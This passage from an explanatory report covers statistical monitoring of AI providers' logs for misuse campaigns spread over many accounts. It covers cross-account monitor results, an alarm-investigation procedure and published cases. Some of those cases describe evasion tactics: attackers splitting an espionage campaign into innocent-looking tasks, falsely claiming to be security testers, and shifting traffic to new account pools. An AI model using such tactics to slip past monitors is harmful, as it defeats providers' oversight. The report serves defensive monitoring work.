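Detection rates calculated from an invented log may not hold for real data, which have seasons, busy days and other complications. Nordin and colleagues' anthrax simulations, which used real clinic records, also show the drawback of a stricter threshold. The clinics served about 9% of the Minneapolis–St. Paul population. The researchers simulated 1,000 releases for each of several infection rates, and took the delay before patients saw a doctor from a 1979 outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The detection system used a scan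 statistic with windows of up to three days.

They compared a threshold that allows about four false alarms a year with one that allows about one every two years:

| Mall visitors infected | Detected, four false alarms a year | Detected, one false alarm every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 85% |
| 4% | 6% | 0.7% |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of eight lowered the detection rate by only eight percentage points at the higher infection rate. At the lower infection rate, neither threshold was useful. The 6% isn't evidence of detection, because chance alone could produce that many alarms in the ten days after each release.

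Ordinary illness also made releases harder to detect. With 16% of visitors infected, the system detected 87% of summer releases but only 53% of winter ones, when more patients had coughs and colds. A query log could have the same problem during a news event or a university term, when many people ask innocent questions about a sensitive subject.

Nordin and colleagues also estimated how the system would perform if the clinics covered 36% of the population. It then detected every release that infected 10% of visitors, three quarters of them within seven days. These results are identical to those for a 40% infection rate with the original coverage, which suggests that the simulation added four times as many anthrax patients without adding the ordinary patients that more clinics would bring. If so, the estimate is too optimistic. Coverage still matters to AI providers, because each company sees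 only part of a campaign that divides its queries among several companies. Sharing data would help less than the extra flags alone suggest, because the companies would also be combining their innocent traffic.

When a provider tests its monitor with invented campaigns, the results will probably be too optimistic, because people, unlike anthrax, can change their behaviour to avoid detection.

### A monitor that compares accounts

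Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a monitor designed for misuse that is spread over many accounts, where each conversation may look harmless. It handles each new request in four steps:

1. A language model gives the request and its conversation a suspicion score between zero and one.
2. The monitor turns the conversation into an embedding and assigns it to the most similar cluster of earlier conversations, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
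3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates. If the sum of the highest scores passes a threshold and enough of them are individually suspicious, the monitor sends the evidence for closer examination. It also does this if the new request has a high score by itself.
4. A language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to allow or refuse the request.

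Comparing each request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation, and about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay. Summing the scores lets several moderately suspicious conversations trigger an examination that none would trigger alone.

Brown and colleagues hid simulated cyberattack campaigns in ordinary coding and web-browsing conversations, with 10 or 100 times as many benign conversations as harmful ones. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests, and defined the false-positive rate as the share of benign conversations in which the monitor refused something. For comparison, they also tested a standard monitor that judges each conversation separately.

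| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-account | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Cross-account, looser threshold | 85% | 4.3% |

Part of the drop from 81–87% to 66% comes from the stricter threshold rather than the extra benign traffic. With a looser threshold, the monitor caught 85% of campaigns in the larger log, but it also refused something in more of the benign conversations. The standard monitor caught as many only at a false-positive rate of 9%. Comparing accounts therefore helped in both logs, though the extra traffic made detection harder. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, so a newer model might do better.

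The false-positive rates are a bigger problem. In one example, Brown and colleagues mixed 272 harmful conversations with 27,200 benign ones. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would refuse about 400 of the benign conversations. Even if it also refused every harmful one, only about 40% of the refused conversations would be harmful. Real logs probably contain far more than 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. In a million benign conversations, the same rate gives 14,700 false positives, far too many to justify bans. A provider could instead use the monitor for screening, rank the clusters by the strength of their evidence, and send only the strongest to investigators.

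## Investigating an alarm and reporting it

An investigator who receives an alarm has a series, a date and an unlikely count. Most of the ordinary explanations leave traces in account records or in the provider's own list of changes, so the investigator can check them without opening anybody's conversations. A sensible order is:

1. Remove duplicates, and see whether one heavy account explains the count.
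2. Look for updates to the classifier, the usage policy or the AI model.
3. Look for new customers, news events and authorised safety testing.
4. Run a single test, stated in advance, on data that arrive after the alarm.

People usually need to read conversations only after this, unless the subject is so dangerous that the provider would review even one credible query.

### Duplicates and heavy accounts

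The analyst first removes repeated copies of the same conversation and counts the accounts behind the remaining flags. With clumped flags (a variance of four), an average of about 1.4 accounts a day set off flags in a series of the example log. If three accounts produced all nine flags, the day was ordinary, because three or more accounts set off flags on 16% of days. If nine accounts produced one flag each, the day was very unusual, because the chance of nine or more accounts setting off flags in a day is one in 66,000.

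A heavily used account may still be dangerous, but the provider can review that one user without suspecting a coordinated campaign. Conversely, several accounts can belong to one person. In September 2026, Anthropic described a single operator in Bangladesh who ran a fake-news operation through 29 accounts.

The analyst also has to remove duplicates from the baseline, or a real burst will look too ordinary.

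### Classifier, policy and model updates

An update to the classifier or the usage policy usually affects many series at once. If a new classifier flags 30% more conversations in every category, the example log's daily total rises from 2,000 to 2,600, while chance typically moves it by only about 45. An update that affects only one category is much harder to detect, because that category's total would rise from 50 to 65, and chance produces a total that high in one of the 40 categories about once a day.

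Re-scoring the day's conversations with the old classifier shows whether the update caused the burst. If the old classifier finds only three flags in the series, the burst came from the update.

Investigations can also lead to classifier updates. Anthropic built new detections after many of the operations it disrupted, so a category may get more flags after a successful investigation simply because the classifier now covers a pattern it used to miss.

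Model releases and safeguards can move misuse from one model to another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, of secretly collecting Claude's answers to train its own model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also reports that another Chinese company, Zhipu, gave up on Fable because of its cybersecurity safeguards and switched to the older Opus 4.6. A provider that counts misuse separately for each model would see a burst in both cases, but the total across all models would show that the misuse had only moved.

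### New customers, news and authorised testing

When many flags come from newly opened accounts, a business customer may have just arrived, which the sales team can confirm, or somebody may have opened a batch of accounts for a campaign. A news story usually raises the same subject in many populations, along with harmless questions about it, while a campaign may stay within a few.

A matching news story doesn't rule out misuse, though. Anthropic found that several influence operations had timed their work to national elections. In Kenya, one operator ordered political posts in batches of 50, many praising a minister for stopping an electricity price rise.

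The provider should use its own list of approved testers to identify authorised safety testing and ignore what users claim about themselves. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Even a real record as a tester may prove little. One attacker in Anthropic's September 2026 report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted.

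Looking for innocent explanations creates a look-elsewhere problem of its own. If an analyst considers 20 possible causes, and each has a 10% chance of falling in the right week by coincidence, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. A proposed explanation should therefore have a consequence that the analyst can check. If the cause was a news story, for example, harmless questions about it should have increased too.

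### One test on later data

Suppose the nine flags arrive on a Tuesday and none of these checks explains them. That evening, the analyst writes down a test. She will count flags in the same series, using the same classifier version, from Wednesday to the following Tuesday, and 24 or more will count as confirmation. The series averages 14 flags a week, so under the Poisson model it would reach 24 by chance in 0.9% of weeks.

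This test needs no correction for the original 1,000 series. The monitor chose this one because of its flags on Tuesday. If those flags were due to chance, they don't affect later flags, so this series is no more likely than any other to have a busy week.

The analyst loses this advantage by leaving choices open. Trying three different windows brings back a trial factor of up to three. According to Grosso and colleagues, some physicists call extending a test until it succeeds "keep-looking bias". They also quote Rosenfeld's warning that "all it takes is a little enthusiasm" to turn a two- or three-sigma fluctuation into a four- or five-sigma one.

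The test also assumes that one day's flags don't affect the next day's. A persistent user from Tuesday may still be active on Wednesday, so the analyst should check logs from past quiet periods to see how often a series stays busy after a burst. Flags can also clump within a day. With a variance of four, the series would reach 24 flags by chance about 5% of the time, and the threshold should be around 30.

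Running the test doesn't require reading any conversations. If the Poisson model holds, fewer than one of the year's 87 chance alarms at nine flags would pass. A campaign that adds three flags a day throughout the week would pass 98% of the time, but one that adds one flag a day would pass only 28% of the time.

A benign surge, such as three extra flags a day from an overlooked classifier update, has the same 98% chance of passing the test as the campaign. The test can show that a rise is real and has continued, but investigators still have to find its cause.

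### Campaigns that end too soon

A week can be too long to wait. Anthropic described one attack in which criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another group attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. Either campaign could be over before a seven-day test ended, so a burst that fails the test isn't necessarily due to chance. For severe misuse, investigators should start reading the queries while the test is still running.

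Banned operators sometimes return. Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it, and the operator was back within days. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Here too, a provider can make a prediction before the data arrive, by writing down the distinctive features of a banned campaign and then testing whether they reappear in new accounts.

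If nobody returns, the provider has to rely on evidence from the original period that the monitor didn't use.

### Payment details, infrastructure and content

Payment details can show that apparently separate accounts belong together. Anthropic found shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing among accounts that it traced to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Outside records can help too. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account whose email address was reportedly also used to send phishing messages.

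A search for links between accounts also needs a trial factor. Nine accounts form 36 pairs. If an investigator compares 20 properties, and unrelated accounts match on each property once in 1,000 pairs, the chance of at least one coincidental match is 51%. If they match on each property only once in a million pairs, the chance is about one in 1,400. A shared popular email service is therefore weak evidence of a link, while a shared payment card is strong evidence. But if the monitor formed the group by matching payment cards, the shared card is not additional evidence.

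Shared infrastructure is harder to interpret because resellers give many unrelated people access through the same network. One network in the Anthropic report managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. A shared network address may show only that two users bought access from the same reseller.

The content of queries can be much more direct evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes workers in a Cambodian scam operation who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), people running an influence operation asked ChatGPT to edit work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid detection.

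Even when a provider knows exactly who did what, the intent can remain unclear. Anthropic describes five cases of biological research that could support either medicine or weapons, and does not claim that the scientists intended harm. In two of them, which involved venoms and toxins, it banned the accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions. A provider can sometimes enforce a clear rule like this without deciding whether the research was malicious, but it shouldn't count the ban as proof that the alarm had detected a weapons project.

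### Thirty-nine signals and no known outbreaks

To measure how often alarms are right, investigators need to know what really happened, which can be hard to establish. For example, *Multistate analysis of prospective Legionnaires' disease cluster detection using SaTScan, 2011–2015* simulated disease surveillance in ten states, and none of its 39 signals matched any of the 36 outbreaks that health departments had investigated.

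Most of the signals were probably false alarms, given the number of scans. The researchers ran 1,460 daily analyses, and about 73 of those should be significant at the 5% level by chance. They counted largely overlapping signals as one, so 39 separate signals isn't surprising. If all 39 were due to chance, about a fifth of them, or eight, should also have p-values below 0.01. The study found seven.

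The researchers also ran a retrospective scan of all five years and found nothing significant, which they took as further evidence that the signals weren't real. This evidence is fairly weak, because the retrospective scan had to correct for clusters at any time in five years, while each daily scan considered only clusters that were still active. A real outbreak of four cases could therefore be significant in a daily scan but not in the retrospective one.

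The lack of matches is also weak evidence, because the scans could not have found many of the known outbreaks. Fourteen of the 36 involved travel, and the scans used patients' home addresses rather than the hotels where they might have caught the disease. Another five had cases too far apart in time for the scan's 90-day limit. The other 17 were detectable in principle, but the scans missed them, perhaps because so many outbreaks were tiny, with a median of two cases.

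Nobody investigated the 39 signals, so a few could have been outbreaks that health departments missed. The system most likely raised many false alarms and also missed real outbreaks.

A provider that tests its monitor against known campaigns faces the same difficulty. If it groups users by language and account type, it may miss a campaign whose members share only a payment card, just as the scans missed patients who shared only a hotel. If it learned of the known campaigns mainly through outside tips, an alarm that matches none of them may still be real.

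### What first exposed known campaigns

AI companies sometimes explain how they discovered a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), for example, credits a lead from WhatsApp. Other cases started in different ways:

| Campaign | Reported by | What first drew attention |
|---|---|---|
| Cambodian scam network | OpenAI | Lead from WhatsApp |
| Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner |
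| Political posts in Kenya | Anthropic | Tip from OpenAI |
| Covert access to Claude for virologists | Anthropic | One blocked request about the chikungunya virus |
| Election manipulation platform in Malaysia | Anthropic | Unspecified internal detections |
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage | Anthropic | "the sustained nature of the attack" |

In the virology case, a single flag led Anthropic to a platform that served dozens of researchers. A classifier had blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated further because of the request's content and its link to a military research institute. A monitor that responds only to unusual counts could have missed the platform.

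In the espionage case, the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts. Anthropic doesn't explain which measure of "sustained" activity triggered the detection. The attackers sent thousands of requests at their peak, often several a second, which would stand out in a count of requests. But they had divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate, so the campaign might have stood out much less in a count of flagged conversations.

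The distillation campaigns come closest to a statistical cluster. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Similar prompts arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow abilities. Chance can't plausibly explain repetition on that scale. It was harder to show that the traffic didn't come from a large legitimate project, and for that Anthropic used network addresses, other technical records and, in some cases, information from industry partners.

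Other companies face similar campaigns. Just Security reports that three leading American developers disclosed such campaigns in February 2026, and Anthropic notes that Google published a tracker of distillation attacks that year. A count can help find these operations, but the public evidence doesn't show how often a statistical alarm first exposed one.

The word "cluster" can be misleading here. When OpenAI writes that it banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, it means accounts that worked together, whether or not they produced an unusual number of harmful queries. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach based on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", which could include statistical scans but doesn't require them.

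Anthropic's reports on these campaigns and OpenAI's case studies of the Cambodian scams don't include a false-alarm rate, a trial factor, or the number of alarms that investigators dismissed. The nearest figure comes from Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. The search found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That gives some idea of how much harmless work such a search turns up, but it isn't a false-alarm rate, because Anthropic was looking for activity by particular institutions rather than following up statistical alarms.

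The published cases can't fill this gap. Anthropic chose them because they were the most notable and novel, so they are all successes, and readers can't tell how many other investigations found nothing.

### What an alarm report should contain

A useful alarm report gives readers enough information to recalculate the result and disagree with it. It should list everything the monitor searched, describe how the provider estimated the expected count, and give the date the settings last changed. It should also include both the local and the global p-value. The expected number of false alarms a year is probably the easiest figure for managers to understand.

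Suppose the provider with the example log froze its monitor four weeks before the nine flags appeared. The ordinary checks found nothing, and the series had 15 flags in the following week. The report could read:

| Item | Entry for the nine flags |
|---|---|
| Search space | 40 categories × 25 populations = 1,000 series; one-day windows; one classifier threshold |
| Background model | Independent series, each Poisson with an average of two flags a day |
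| Tuning history | Frozen four weeks before the alarm; no extra trial factor |
| Local p-value | 0.00024, or one in 4,200 |
| Global p-value | 0.21 for one day; trial factor about 890 |
| Expected false alarms | 87 a year at nine flags or more |
| If the variance is four | Local p-value 0.011; about 3,900 false alarms a year |
| Ordinary causes | No duplicates or heavy account; no relevant update, new customer, news event or authorised test |
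| Follow-up | Threshold of 24 flags in seven days, set on the day of the alarm; 15 observed, p = 0.43 |
| Decision | Not confirmed; no conversations read; ordinary monitoring continues |

The provider should write a report like this for every alarm, including the ones it dismisses. After a year, it can compare the number of alarms with the 87 it expected. If there were 300, and investigators found hardly any campaigns, the background model is probably wrong. The provider could also publish yearly totals of alarms, confirmed campaigns and benign surges, but keep the exact thresholds private, since attackers could use them to work out how many flagged queries they can send without being noticed.
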